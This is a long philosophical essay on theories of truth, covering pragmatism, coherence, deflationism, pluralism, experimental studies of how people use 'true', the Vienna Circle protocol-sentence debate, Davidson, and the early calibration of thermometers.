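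Russell also objected to James's definition with the case of a person who fears that nobody else exists. Believing that other people exist would make this person happier, and the belief might work well in practice even if it were false. By James's definition, it would then be true. But a lonely person wants other people to exist, and would not be comforted to learn that believing in them is useful. Russell concluded that, on this definition, "A exists" can be true even if A does not exist.

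Bertrand Russell argued that William James had confused two meanings of "works". A scientific hypothesis works if what follows from it agrees with observation. A belief works in James's sense if holding it has good effects, including on the person's feelings and actions. Success in science therefore does not support James's wider notion.

James answered in 1909 that usefulness explains why people have beliefs but is not a premise from which they infer them. He also said that he had always taken realities for granted, which is fair and removes the crudest counterexamples. But if the belief in other people is true only when there are other people, their existence determines whether the belief is true, and its good effects play no part.

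### Activities that hang together

Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, draws on both Bridgman and James in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). He thinks that nobody can check a theory against an ultimate reality, so scientists can do nothing to pursue absolute truth. By contrast, laboratories know how to work towards the ideal of a virus test with no false negatives, even though they may never produce one.

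Chang therefore begins with activities. An activity is "operationally coherent" if its parts fit together so that people can achieve their aims. In riding a bicycle, the rider's movements must fit the machine, and in satellite navigation, the equipment must fit abstract theory. In *Truth*, a chapter of the same book, Chang (2022) defines the truth of a basic empirical statement in terms of the coherent activities people can carry out by relying on it. The truth of other statements is based on the truth of these. On this view, truth comes in degrees, and systems of practice that cannot be translated into each other may each contain true statements.

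Chang answers the charge that this makes truth a matter of convenience by saying that people do not choose what works. A navigator who relies on a false map runs aground no matter what he wants. This is a better answer than James could give, because Chang does not count the mere comfort of believing something as success.

In *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, Dewulf (2026) argues that Chang's central notion, operational coherence, is still ambiguous. On Dewulf's reading, whether an activity is coherent depends on how the person doing it evaluates it. Chang does not say clearly what limits these evaluations, so each person might have their own truths. Chang does require that people not deceive themselves, that the coherence be complete, and that a mind-independent reality help to cause their success. Dewulf replies that these conditions conflict with Chang's wish to treat science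 as continuous with everyday life, and suggests relying on the community and history of a practice instead. But that makes it harder for Chang to defend the authority of science by appeal to truth and progress.

Given the condition about causes, a realist will ask why an independent reality that makes an activity succeed should not also make the statement true. Chang answers in the book's chapter *Realism* that realities are themselves "mind-framed", meaning that we can pick them out only through our concepts. A realist can accept that we need concepts to pick out neutrons and still hold that neutrons decay whether or not anyone has those concepts.

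The definition also fits some statements better than others. Sailors can navigate by the stars on the assumption that the Earth stands still at the centre of the sky, while engineers who send probes to Mars assume that it moves. Chang can say that each assumption is true to the extent that it supports its practice. A realist will answer that the sailors rely only on where the stars appear from the deck, which is the same on both assumptions. Probably no activity relies on the statement that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on a particular day. If no possible activity would rely on it either, the statement is not true on Chang's definition, although it seems as capable of truth as any other statement about what someone did.

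### Perspectives on the same facts

Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) concedes less to relativism. Massimi holds that scientists always know the world from a perspective, meaning the knowledge claims, instruments and methods available to a community at a given time. She does not hold that facts vary with perspectives.

One of Massimi's cases is the atomic nucleus. In one model, the nucleus is a drop of liquid, which explains how it can split. In another, its particles move in separate shells, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are especially stable. The models conflict if taken literally. Massimi takes them as tools that let different groups of physicists work out what is possible, and so jointly learn about stable phenomena that none of the models depicts completely.

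In 2010, Anjan Chakravartty argued against earlier perspectivists that such cases involve no perspectival knowledge. A nucleus may be disposed to behave like a drop under some conditions and like a set of shells under others. If so, it is an ordinary fact that the nucleus has both dispositions, and anyone can state that fact from any perspective. Massimi can accept such facts and still insist that people needed several perspectives to discover them. Her view is then a thesis about how people come to know things, and is compatible with the correspondence theory.

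It is less clear that the same holds for kinds of things. Massimi thinks that communities group phenomena into kinds over time, and that these groupings remain open to revision. If "neutron" is such a grouping, human decisions help determine which particles the neutron sentence is about, but not how long those particles last. Physicists in 1850 had no word for neutrons and no way of timing their decay, but on Massimi's view this made no difference to how long neutrons lasted.

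## Truth with no nature, or with several

Correspondence, coherence and epistemic theories usually offer one account of what truth consists in for every subject. Deflationists reply that truth has no nature for these theories to describe, while pluralists hold that it consists in different things in different subjects.

### What the word "true" is for

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held in 1927 that to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered. *What is truth*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues similarly that whether it is true that it is raining depends only on the weather, and whether it is true that pigs grunt depends only on pigs. These two truths share no subject matter, so truth is not a separate topic in addition to rain and pigs.

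If so, it may seem odd that languages have the word at all. Quine's answer was that people need it to generalise. An engineer who trusts a laboratory but has not read its latest report can say "Everything in the report is true". Without the word, the engineer would have to say that if the report states that copper conducts electricity, then it does, and if it states that lead floats, then it does, and so on through every proposition a report could contain. The equivalence schema lets a reader unpack the short version again:

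1. Everything in the report is true.
2. The report states that a free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds.
3. So the proposition that a free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds is true.
4. That proposition is true if and only if a free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds.
5. So a free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds.

The conclusion concerns only neutrons. Wyatt, in *In defence of the villain*, uses a similar example, "nothing that Bruno says about microbiology is true", which might explain why someone doesn't rely on Bruno. A being that could think infinitely long thoughts could give the same explanation without the word "true", by thinking, for every p about microbiology, that if Bruno says that p, then not p. Wyatt infers that "true" is a convenience here and doesn't pick out an explanatory property.

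Deflationists used to hold that there is no property of truth. Most now accept one but call it insubstantial, which on Wyatt's account means that no fact obtains because certain things are true and others are not. Paul Horwich, whose *Truth* (1990) is the standard defence of deflationism, holds that the whole theory consists of the instances of the schema. Field, who in 1972 had wanted a causal account of what connects words to things, later became a deflationist too. He came to see "'neutron' denotes neutrons" as being as trivial as the schema, at least for a speaker who already understands the word. If the schema is all there is to truth, truth conditions cannot explain what sentences mean, because one must already understand a sentence to learn anything from its instance of the schema. Horwich and Field accept this and explain meaning by how people use words.

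### Independence of method, without a theory of truth

It might seem that people who deny that truth has a nature must also give up objective truth. In fact a deflationist can reach the realist's conclusion in three lines. Suppose that free neutrons do live less than 880 seconds on average:

1. In any possible situation, the proposition that they do is true if and only if they do.
2. If nobody had ever had a method for timing neutrons, they would still have lived less than 880 seconds on average.
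3. So if nobody had ever had such a method, the proposition would still have been true.

The first line is the schema, applied to imaginary situations as well as the actual one. The second is an ordinary claim about neutrons, supported by physics, in which a neutron's decay does not depend on anyone's ability to time it. An idealist may deny the second line, but that is a disagreement about neutrons, on which deflationism is neutral. The schema is also neutral on bivalence, which follows only if one adds that, for every proposition, either it or its negation holds. Dummett declined to assume that.

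On this view, to call the neutron finding objectively correct is to say that neutrons live that long and would do so whatever anyone believed or measured. A correspondence theorist may object that this leaves out an explanation, since the finding is surely true because of how long neutrons live. Horwich replies that physics explains why neutrons live that long, and the truth of the proposition then follows by the schema. The neutron's lifetime therefore still explains why the finding is true, without a relation of correspondence.

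Even this thin account rules out equating truth with justification. Wright pointed out in *Truth and Objectivity* that the schema implies that if it is not true that Austen wrote ten sentences, then it is true that she did not. The inference fails if "justified" replaces "true", since historians may have no evidence either way. Wright thought this refuted deflationism, because it shows that "true" sets a standard for assertions beyond justification. Deflationists can reply that the standard is only that one should assert that Austen wrote ten sentences if she did, and likewise for every other case.

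### Can the schema prove general laws?

Each case of the law "No proposition is true together with its negation" follows easily from the schema. If "Austen wrote ten sentences" and its negation were both true, she would have written ten and not written ten. But a theory consisting only of instances of the schema cannot prove the law itself, because a proof can use only finitely many instances, and those do not settle whether the law holds for all other propositions. Tarski knew this, and his definition of truth has general clauses, like those for "not" and "or" in the toy language. Anil Gupta, an American logician, raised this objection against Horwich in 1993.

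Horwich replied that if someone sees that the same proof would work for any proposition, they may conclude that the law holds for all of them. Field preferred to treat the letter "p" in the schema as part of the language, so that one can reason with the schema itself and not just with its instances. Both replies add something modest to the instances, so Horwich's original claim that the instances are the whole theory was too strong.

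A deflationist could also adopt Tarski's general clauses. In the late 1990s Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland objected that a property with no nature should not produce new results about numbers, as truth does under these clauses. If one adds the clauses to the usual axioms of arithmetic, and allows mathematical induction in proofs about which sentences are true, one can prove that the axioms are consistent. Gödel had shown that the axioms alone cannot prove this unless they are inconsistent. Field answered that the new results come from the extra use of induction, which is a principle about numbers. Logicians have shown that without this extra induction the clauses prove nothing new in arithmetic, which supports Field's answer.

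### Why true beliefs help people

A traveller wants to be in Bath by noon and believes that the nine o'clock coach will get her there. She takes it and arrives in time. We would naturally say that she succeeded because her belief was true. If truth explains success, it seems to be more than a device for generalising.

A deflationist can explain how a true belief helps someone succeed without using the word "true". Suppose a traveller wanted to be in Bath by noon and believed that the coach would get her there. She took it, and it got her there. "True beliefs help people get what they want" generalizes over many explanations of this form. Critics feel that these explanations have something in common that the generalization leaves out. But the deflationist can say what they have in common without using "true" either. In each case, the person acted in a way that would work if p, and p, where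 p is what that person believed.

That seems adequate for explaining success, but it is less clear what makes the traveller's state of mind a belief about a coach. If the answer is some causal connection between beliefs and coaches, then much of what Field wanted in 1972 is still needed, but in a theory of belief rather than a theory of truth.

### One role and several ways to fill it

Pluralists observe that the correspondence theory suits some subjects much better than others. *Speaking Truth*, an essay from the University of Connecticut, calls the theory promising but says it fails to explain moral and political truth, which can make people cynical about whether such truth exists. The restricted coherence theory uses another definition for such subjects. Pluralists try to explain why both are definitions of *truth*.

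In *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright collected platitudes that anyone who understands the word would accept. With some additions from his later papers, they include:

- To assert something is to present it as true.
- A true statement corresponds to the facts, or tells things as they are.
- If a statement can be true or false, so can its negation.
- A statement can be justified without being true, and true without being justified.
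- Truth does not come in degrees.
- What is true at one time is true at all times, once the statement includes its date.

Even a coherence theorist can accept the second platitude, because it doesn't explain what facts are. Together the platitudes describe a role, and any property that satisfies them in a given subject is truth in that subject. This property may be correspondence in the full sense in physics and superassertibility, Wright's term for lasting justification, in comedy.

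The American philosopher Michael Lynch developed the idea in *Truth as One and Many* (2009). He emphasised that true beliefs are the correct ones to have and that inquiry aims at them. For morals he proposed a demanding kind of coherence. A moral judgement is true if it belongs to a body of moral judgements that stays coherent however much people improve it, and that also fits non-moral truths. Unlike Wright, Lynch holds that truth is a single property, which other properties realise in different subjects, much as presidents and monarchs fill the office of head of state.

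### Two tests of objectivity

Wright thought that almost any subject with standards for assertion can contain truths. Whether to be a realist about a subject then depends on how objective its truths are. Two of his tests for objectivity are especially useful here.

A subject passes the test he called *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it involves a fault in how somebody formed an opinion, such as missing information, carelessness, prejudice or a defective instrument. Disagreements do not count if they arise only because a statement is vague or because one person requires more evidence than another.

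The other test, *width of cosmological role*, concerns what the facts in a subject can explain besides people's beliefs about them. Wright's example was the wetness of some rocks, which can explain why someone believes they are wet, but also why that person slipped and why lichen grows there.

The neutron sentence passes both tests. If two physicists disagree about it, and the disagreement isn't due to vagueness or a difference in caution, at least one of them has bad data or has made a mistake with good data. The lifetime of neutrons also explains how many decays a detector records and how much helium formed in the early universe, long before anyone had beliefs about neutrons.

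The statement "*Persuasion* is a more moving novel than *Emma*" does much worse. Two people may have read both books attentively and know equally much about them, yet disagree without either necessarily having made a mistake. If the statement is true, its truth might explain why readers weep or recommend the book, but only through their responses to it. The words on the page also have effects that don't depend on readers' responses, such as how much paper the printer needs, but how moving the novel is plays no part in those.

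Disagreement is a less clear test than it looks. Suppose readers could come to know every truth about novels. Then whoever holds the false opinion about *Persuasion* has failed to recognise a truth they could have recognised. That looks like a fault, so even taste seems to pass the test. Shapiro and William Taschek raised this difficulty in 1996. Wright's response relies on intuitionist logic, in which showing that a disagreement cannot be faultless does not amount to identifying a fault. The width test has no such problem and is more relevant to whether truth depends on methods. If a fact had effects before anyone could investigate it, it is hard to see how it could consist in the outcome of an investigation.

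### Neutrons and novels in one sentence

People combine subjects all the time. "A free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds, and *Persuasion* is moving" may well be true, and a pluralist has to say in what way. It does not correspond to the facts in the full sense, because its second half does not. Nor need it be superassertible, because its first half might be true although no evidence could show it. Arguments raise the same problem, as the philosopher Christine Tappolet pointed out in 1997:

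1. Every novel in which parted lovers reunite is moving.
2. *Persuasion* is a novel in which parted lovers reunite.
3. So *Persuasion* is moving.

A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. If one premise is true in the way that judgements of taste are, and the other in the way that reports of a plot are, it is unclear which property the argument preserves. Tappolet suggested that it must be a property that the premises and the conclusion all share. But then this property is truth, and the pluralist's several properties seem unnecessary.

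Doug Edwards answered the problem about compounds by saying that a sentence with "and" is true because each half is true in its own way. The logical atomists had the same solution, but with only one way of being true at the bottom level. On arguments, Lynch can agree with Tappolet that a single property passes from premises to conclusion, but add that a simple statement has it only by having a more specific one, just as a thing is coloured only by being red, blue or some other colour. Jc Beall instead proposed using a logic in which several values count as true, and a valid argument never leads from these values to one that doesn't.

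These answers make pluralism consistent, but they leave a problem about logic. Superassertibility does not guarantee that either a statement or its negation is true, so the law "A or not A" may fail for statements about novels even if it holds for statements about neutrons. Lynch proposed that an argument mixing subjects should use only the logical rules that all of them allow. A physicist who added a claim about a Jane Austen novel to a proof would then have fewer rules available, unless the physicist finished the proof first.

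Tappolet's challenge also helps the deflationist, who can handle mixed sentences with the truth schema and logic, without any list of truth properties. A deflationist can also adopt both of Wright's tests, since they compare subject matters, such as neutrons and novels, and don't require two kinds of truth. The main difference between the positions concerns whether a judgement of taste or morals could be true even if no amount of reflection would support it. A pluralist who defines moral truth in terms of lasting coherence can rule this out by definition, while a deflationist who wants to rule it out has to argue from what morality is like.

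### What people call true

Deflationists ask how people ordinarily use "true", and pluralists rely on platitudes that people are supposed to accept, so both have reason to care about experiments. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed about 300 people in the 1930s and found many notions of truth, none of them dominant. The philosopher Asay has re-examined those surveys and disputes Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski's reading of them.

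*Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth* (Reuter and Brun, 2022) describes a more controlled experiment that Barnard and Ulatowski published in 2013. Online participants read either about Anna, who works out that 30 + 55 = 85, or about Bruno, who says that his freshly painted house is blue. They rated the statement "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.63 for the house and 2.81 for the sum. The difference fits the pluralist's division between empirical and mathematical truth, but the experiment measured responses to a philosophical formula, which may differ from how people use the word "true".

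Reuter and Brun therefore asked about particular statements. In one story, Robert says that Jill is at a party because she told him she would go, but she has changed her plans. In another, Maria says that a certain Rolex is in her safe, not knowing that a burglar has taken it. Each of 91 participants read one story, and 59.6% of those who read about the party and 56.8% of those who read about the watch called the speaker's answer true. When the researchers reversed the set-up, so that the speaker forgot what they knew but happened to be right, 65.2% called the answer about the party true, but only 35.4% said the same of the answer about the watch.

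People who called Maria's answer true may have meant that she was honest. To test this, Reuter and Brun ran a third study with 137 people and first asked some of them whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge. Everyone asked agreed that she had, and 51.1% of them still called her answer true, compared with 71.1% of those who were not asked the extra question. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that honesty accounts for only some of the answers.

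The same person may also switch. Reuter, in *The Ambiguity of ‘True’ in English, German, and Chinese*, gave 159 English speakers two stories each, one everyday and one scientific. In the scientific ones a student repeats her father's wrong formula for sugar, or a scientist reports a distance to a galaxy that rests on manipulated data. Fifty-eight people called the everyday answer true and the scientific one false. Answers to the party and sugar stories differed in the same direction in three languages:

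| Language | Participants | Called the party answer true | Called the sugar answer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 | 46.8% | 12.7% |
| German | 80 | 51.3% | 12.5% |
| Mandarin | 79 | 72.2% | 30.4% |

Reuter concludes that "true" is ambiguous even in empirical matters. He acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Tom, who has changed his plans in this version of the party story, is an excellent source on those plans, while a father may know little chemistry, so participants may have been responding to the quality of the evidence rather than to the subject.

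Huber, Künstle and Reuter began without stories in *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*. They had 194 people repeatedly judge which of two words, such as "fact" and "honesty", was closer to a third, and used the answers to map each person's concepts. On average, the maps came closest to what a correspondence theorist would produce. Three months later, the maps of 58 people whose maps were clearly organised predicted about 70% of their verdicts on the party story. Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026) reports what seems to be the fuller version of this research, published in the journal *Cognition*. In that version, 55% of 200 people were closest to correspondence, and 68 of the 128 who returned called the party answer false.

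Much of this division depends on how researchers phrase the question, as Ricciardi and Reuter found in *Truth and Perspective*, which appeared in 2025. They told 435 people a story in which Maria says that Tom is at a party although he is not, or a similar story about a cancelled trip to Boston, and gave each person one of six questions:

| Question | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90.5% |
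| Has Maria said the truth? | 73.9% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 40.6% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40.3% |
| Is the statement in quotation marks true? | 16.9% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3.0% |

About three quarters of those who answered "yes" said they took the speaker's point of view, compared with 16% of those who answered "no". Ricciardi and Reuter leave open whether "true" has two meanings, always involves a point of view, or takes on a point of view from the question, or whether people confuse it with "truthful".

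The last row of the table is the most relevant to theories of truth. Everyone counted in the study had correctly answered that Tom was not at the party, or that Joe was not in Boston, and almost everyone then denied that it was true that he was there, in line with the equivalence schema. Correspondence theorists and deflationists both predict this, so the result cannot decide between them. The "yes" answers in the rows above give the coherence theory little support, because they concern whether a statement fits what one speaker knew at the time, while coherence theorists normally require fit with a much larger set of beliefs.

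Judgments of truth also depend on the speaker's intentions. *Intuitive Theories of Truth* (Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was, yet reached opposite verdicts on it depending on whether its source meant to inform or to deceive. The paper suggests that people may refuse to call a statement true to avoid misleading others or lending credit to a deceiver. A survey that asks whether a laboratory's statement about neutrons is true may therefore partly measure trust in the laboratory. Asking whether it is true that neutrons live less than 880 seconds should come closer to measuring what people believe about neutrons.

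## Whether beliefs can be compared with facts

When researchers ask people whether it is true that Tom is at the party, nearly everyone answers by considering where Tom is. Some philosophers object that nobody can do this directly. People can consider only what they believe about Tom, including what they believe they have seen and heard. This objection has probably done more than any other to turn philosophers against the correspondence theory:

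1. To find out whether a belief corresponds to a fact, a person would have to compare the belief with the fact.
2. People have no access to a fact except by forming beliefs about it.
3. So they can only compare beliefs with other beliefs.
4. So truth is not correspondence to facts.

The last step does not follow. Correspondence is a relation, and a relation can hold between two things that nobody has compared. Two trees on different continents may be the same height even if nobody has measured either. To reach step 4 and challenge the definition of truth, a critic must add that truth has to consist in something people can inspect, which a correspondence theorist denies.

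The objection that beliefs cannot be compared with facts is stronger against correspondence as a criterion of truth than as a definition. "Accept a belief if it corresponds to the facts" is useless advice, because anyone trying to follow it would look, measure and consult records, as they would have done anyway. But Russell, who compared a criterion to a trade-mark, did not offer correspondence as a test.

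Step 3 is also exaggerated. Someone who wonders whether there is sugar in the cupboard opens the door and looks. Looking produces a new belief, but the person looked at the cupboard, not at a belief. The objection still leaves a hard question about justification. If every check ends in another belief that may be mistaken, why does passing every check give us any reason to think that a set of beliefs describes the world correctly?

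### Observation reports that scientists can discard

In the early 1930s, members of the Vienna Circle debated this question by discussing "protocol sentences", scientists' records of what they have observed. Carnap had held that these sentences need no verification. Otto Neurath, a sociologist in the Circle, disagreed in "Protocol Sentences" (1932; English translation in the anthology *Logical Positivism*, 1959). He compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any part of it, but they can never take it into dry dock and start again from nothing.

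Neurath wanted a complete protocol sentence to name the observer. In his example, Otto notes at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 he perceived a table in the room. Errors can enter at each stage, since Otto may have been hallucinating at 3:15, or may write down something he did not think, to amuse himself. Neurath also imagined a scholar called Kalon who writes with both hands at once, reporting with his left that he perceived only a table in the room and with his right that he perceived only a bird there. Scientists cannot keep both reports and may have to drop both.

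Neurath argued that scientists may also discard a report that conflicts with established laws. When any new sentence conflicts with the accepted system, they can reject it as false, or they can accept it as "true" and change the system until it is consistent again. He pictured a sorting machine whose gears are the accepted laws and reports. If someone feeds in a protocol sentence that contradicts them, a bell rings, and people must either replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. It does not matter whose sentence it is, so Neurath might discard his own report in favour of Kalon's. *Neurath Contra Schlick* (Rutte, 1991) quotes Neurath's remark that there is "no court of appeal outside the totality of sentences".

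Neurath was right that scientists sometimes reject observations, including their own. But the bell on his machine rings only when sentences contradict each other, and nothing in his description requires anyone to look at the world before feeding in a sentence.

### Schlick's fairy tale

Moritz Schlick, around whom the Circle had formed, attacked this weakness in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934). He argued that if truth is only agreement among statements, a fairy tale that never contradicts itself is as true as a chemistry textbook. The storyteller could avoid conflict with astronomy by setting the tale on a star that nobody can observe, but need not even do this, since the storyteller could equally demand that astronomers revise their statements to fit the tale. Russell had made the same objection to the idealists with his example of Bishop Stubbs.

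One might answer that scientists keep whichever statements require the fewest changes elsewhere. Schlick replied that we trust a report because we know how people come to make reports of that kind, not because rejecting it would be inconvenient. He supposed that all his books and teachers agreed with one another but contradicted his own observations. He thought Neurath's view would require him to give up his observations because the other statements outnumbered them. Schlick said he would never do this and would sooner regard everyone else as dreaming.

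That is too strong, because someone who sees insects on a wall has good reason to doubt their own eyes if nobody else can see the insects and they do not show up in photographs. But Schlick was right that a report's origin matters. An astronomer's report differs from a fairy tale because light from a star helped to cause the report.

Schlick also wanted some observations to be fixed points. He called them *Konstatierungen*, translated as "confirmations" or "affirmations", and gave examples such as "Here now blue" and "Here two black points coincide". To understand such a statement, a person must attend to what "here" and "now" point to. Schlick inferred that people grasp its meaning and its truth in the same act, so they cannot be mistaken about it. They also cannot write it down, because "here" and "now" lose their meaning on paper. A note that "M. S. perceived blue" at a certain time and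 place is a different statement, and only a hypothesis. Confirmations therefore come at the end of a test and cannot be a foundation on which scientists build. An astronomer, for example, predicts that a star will coincide with the cross-wires of a telescope, looks, and sees that it does.

This certainty is of little use, because by the next day the astronomer has only the note, which may be wrong. It is also doubtful that confirmations are certain. Someone who says "blue" is grouping a colour with others they have seen before, and could group it wrongly. Schlick could answer that a person who misapplies the word has not understood the statement. But then nobody can be certain of having made a confirmation.

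Neurath condemned the whole idea as metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap objected that Schlick had to explain how to translate confirmations into the language of physics. Schlick replied that this is possible, and that a confirmation loses its certainty in translation but still supports the resulting sentence.

### The scientists of our culture

Carl Hempel, who belonged to an allied group in Berlin, defended Neurath and Carnap in "On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth" (1935). He called their view "a restrained coherence theory" and explained how it had developed step by step from the correspondence theory in Wittgenstein's early work. He answered the fairy-tale objection by arguing that no logical feature distinguishes the true system of protocol sentences from its rivals, and that the true system is the one that people, especially the scientists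 of our culture, have actually adopted.

Schlick replied in the same year with the example of a guidebook. If it says that a cathedral has two spires, a visitor can look at the cathedral and compare the sentence with the building. Hempel thought that the visitor really compares the guidebook's sentence with another sentence, which reports what the visitor sees. The visitor does end up with a second sentence, but the number of spires it reports normally depends on how many the cathedral has.

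Russell ridiculed Hempel's position in 1940. Different cultures may adopt different bodies of propositions, so on this view, Russell wrote, "empirical truth can be determined by the police". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey quotes the remark in his introduction to Hempel's selected papers, and adds in *Philosophical Essays, Early and Late* that in 1955 Hempel still found it excruciating to recall his early articles on truth. Hempel's answer also has the same weakness as Young's reply to Walker, because it decides what is true by appeal to a plain fact about which reports scientists have adopted.

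### Alcohol in a vessel

In Jeffrey's view, Hempel and Neurath had confused the definition of truth with a criterion for it. Carnap separated the two at a congress in Paris in 1935, after Tarski's work had convinced him that a consistent definition of truth was possible. Carnap, in *Truth and Confirmation*, compares four sentences, which amount to these:

1. This vessel contains alcohol.
2. The sentence "This vessel contains alcohol" is true.
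3. A chemist now knows that this vessel contains alcohol.
4. A chemist now knows that the sentence "This vessel contains alcohol" is true.

Carnap used "knows" to mean having good but not conclusive evidence. Sentences 1 and 2 are equivalent, as are 3 and 4. But 1 and 3 differ in content, since 1 concerns only a liquid and 3 also concerns what a person knows. So 2 and 3 also differ, and being true is not the same as being known or confirmed.

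Chemists may have confirmed a sentence today that they had not confirmed yesterday, but if the sentence specifies the time it is about, its truth does not change. Carnap also noticed, long before Wright, that for most statements, scientists have confirmed neither the statement nor its negation.

Neurath and others thought that science should do without the word "true" because nobody can ever be certain that it applies. Carnap answered that the same reasoning would rule out the word "alcohol", since no test makes it absolutely certain that a liquid is alcohol. He required only that observations could give some support to applying a word. "True" meets this requirement, because any observation that supports "this is alcohol" gives equal support to "it is true that this is alcohol".

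Carnap then divided testing into two operations. In the first, a person confronts a statement with observation, for example by looking at a desk, seeing a key and accepting "There is a key on my desk". In the second, the person confronts the statement with others that scientists have already accepted, and withdraws a statement if they conflict. Carnap considered observation more important, since there could be no confirmation without it. He preferred "confrontation" to "comparison with facts", which he called misleading rather than false, because the older phrase suggests that reality has a fixed nature regardless of the language we choose to describe it. The language of classical physics, for instance, cannot express some statements of quantum physics.

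In Carnap's account of testing, an observation statement counts as confirmed as long as no previously confirmed statement contradicts it. Johannes Friedl, in a chapter of *Ways of the Scientific World-Conception* (Damböck, Friedl and Höfer 2024), objects that this explains confirmation in terms of confirmation, and that an absence of evidence against a statement is not evidence for it. Carnap described how people trust what they see until something contradicts it, but did not show that this trust is justified.

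Both sides made concessions about observation. Schlick granted that every written report is open to correction. Neurath, as Friedl reports, insisted that protocol sentences must report observations and that anyone who accepts arbitrary sentences as protocols is no longer an empiricist. If so, fairy tales cannot serve as protocol sentences. Carnap treated the choice of protocol sentences as a convention in 1932, but by 1935 he required them to concern things that an observer can settle quickly. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It holds that basic statements are open to revision, but that consistency with other accepted statements is not enough to show that they fit the facts.

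Carnap and Neurath never agreed about truth. Ulf Höfer's chapter in the 2024 volume traces their disagreement through their letters into the mid-1940s. Neurath wanted scientists to call sentences "accepted" instead of "true", but he did not offer "accepted" as a definition of "true".

### Davidson's argument from interpretation

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Donald Davidson agreed that people cannot step outside their beliefs to check them, but argued that this does not cut them off from the world. His argument can be set out in six steps:

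1. Only a belief can justify a belief. A sensation can cause a belief, but it does not say that anything is the case, so it cannot be a reason for one.
2. So if there is a reason to think that our beliefs are mostly true, it must come from the nature of belief, not from a comparison of beliefs with the world.
3. An interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language knows neither what their words mean nor what they believe. The interpreter can only observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances.
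4. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right, and by taking their simplest beliefs to be about whatever regularly causes them.
5. The interpreter and the speakers might seem to share the same errors. But an interpreter who knew everything about the world would have to use the same method, and would also find the speakers mostly right. Since this interpreter makes no mistakes, they would actually be mostly right.
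6. So most of anyone's beliefs are true, and if a belief coheres with the rest, that is a reason to think that it is true as well.

Suppose a woman says a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain, and then puts up an umbrella. An interpreter who translated the sentence as "It is dry" would have to suppose that she is always wrong about the weather and has some strange reason for carrying an umbrella. Davidson held that what regularly causes someone to accept such a sentence helps determine what it means, so "It is raining" is not merely a simpler and more convenient translation.

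On Davidson's view, coherence is evidence of correspondence. He took truth to be a basic notion, clearer than belief or coherence, and did not define it as coherence. Unlike Blanshard, he did not infer the nature of truth from the test for it.

The all-knowing interpreter is the most criticized part of Davidson's argument. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that the argument shows only what would be true if such an interpreter existed. If none exists, it does not follow that our beliefs are mostly true. Davidson does not need the interpreter if causes determine what simple beliefs are about, but then the whole argument depends on that causal claim.

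Critics have tested the causal claim with the sceptic's example of a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a computer. If the brain has always lived this way, then by step 4 its "tree" beliefs are about whatever in the computer regularly causes them, and they may be mostly true. This answers the sceptic by changing what the brain's beliefs are about. It also doesn't cover someone whose brain went into the vat only last night, who would still mean trees by "tree" and could be wrong about everything that seemed nearby.

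John McDowell attacked the first step in *Mind and World* (1994). He argued that if experience only causes beliefs and never gives a reason for them, it is hard to see how thought can be about the world at all. In his view, an experience already presents things as being a certain way. A familiar illusion gives good reason to agree with him. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. Experience can therefore present something as being so without the person believing it. Davidson could reply that such an experience becomes a reason only when the person believes it is reliable, but he would need to argue for this.

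Even if Davidson is right that most of our beliefs are true, this gives little support to any particular scientific claim. Physicists could have mostly true beliefs about rain, umbrellas and laboratory benches and still be wrong that a free neutron lives less than 880 seconds on average.

Davidson came to regret his title. In "Afterthoughts" (1987), he explained that his emphasis on coherence had made only a negative point, that the evidence for a belief must come from a person's other beliefs. He had endorsed a form of correspondence theory in 1969 but later emphatically rejected it, as Glanzberg notes in *The Concept of Truth*.

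### Thermometers before there was a standard

Physicists once faced the comparison problem in practice. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang describes how they tried to establish which thermometers were accurate when they had no accurate thermometer to use as a standard. An instrument maker would mark the level of a liquid at the freezing point of water as 0 and at the boiling point as 100, then divide the distance between the marks into equal parts. This gives correct temperatures only if the liquid expands evenly. Chang reproduces readings from the 1830s which show that not all liquids do:

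| Liquid | Freezing point | | | | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

Each column gives the readings of the three thermometers in the same conditions. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a physicist would have to compare each liquid's volume with the temperature at many points, but measuring the temperature already requires an accurate thermometer.

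In the eighteenth century, Jean-André Deluc of Geneva tried to avoid this circle by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to his calculated values. But the calculation assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, and nobody could test this without an accurate thermometer either.

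Henri Victor Regnault, working in Paris in the 1840s, found a test that required much less theory. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. If a body has only one temperature at a time, two thermometers that give different readings for it cannot both be right. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, where instruments made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees because the glass expands as well as the mercury. Air thermometers, which show temperature by the pressure of enclosed air, agreed to within a few tenths of a degree even when Regnault changed the density of the air.

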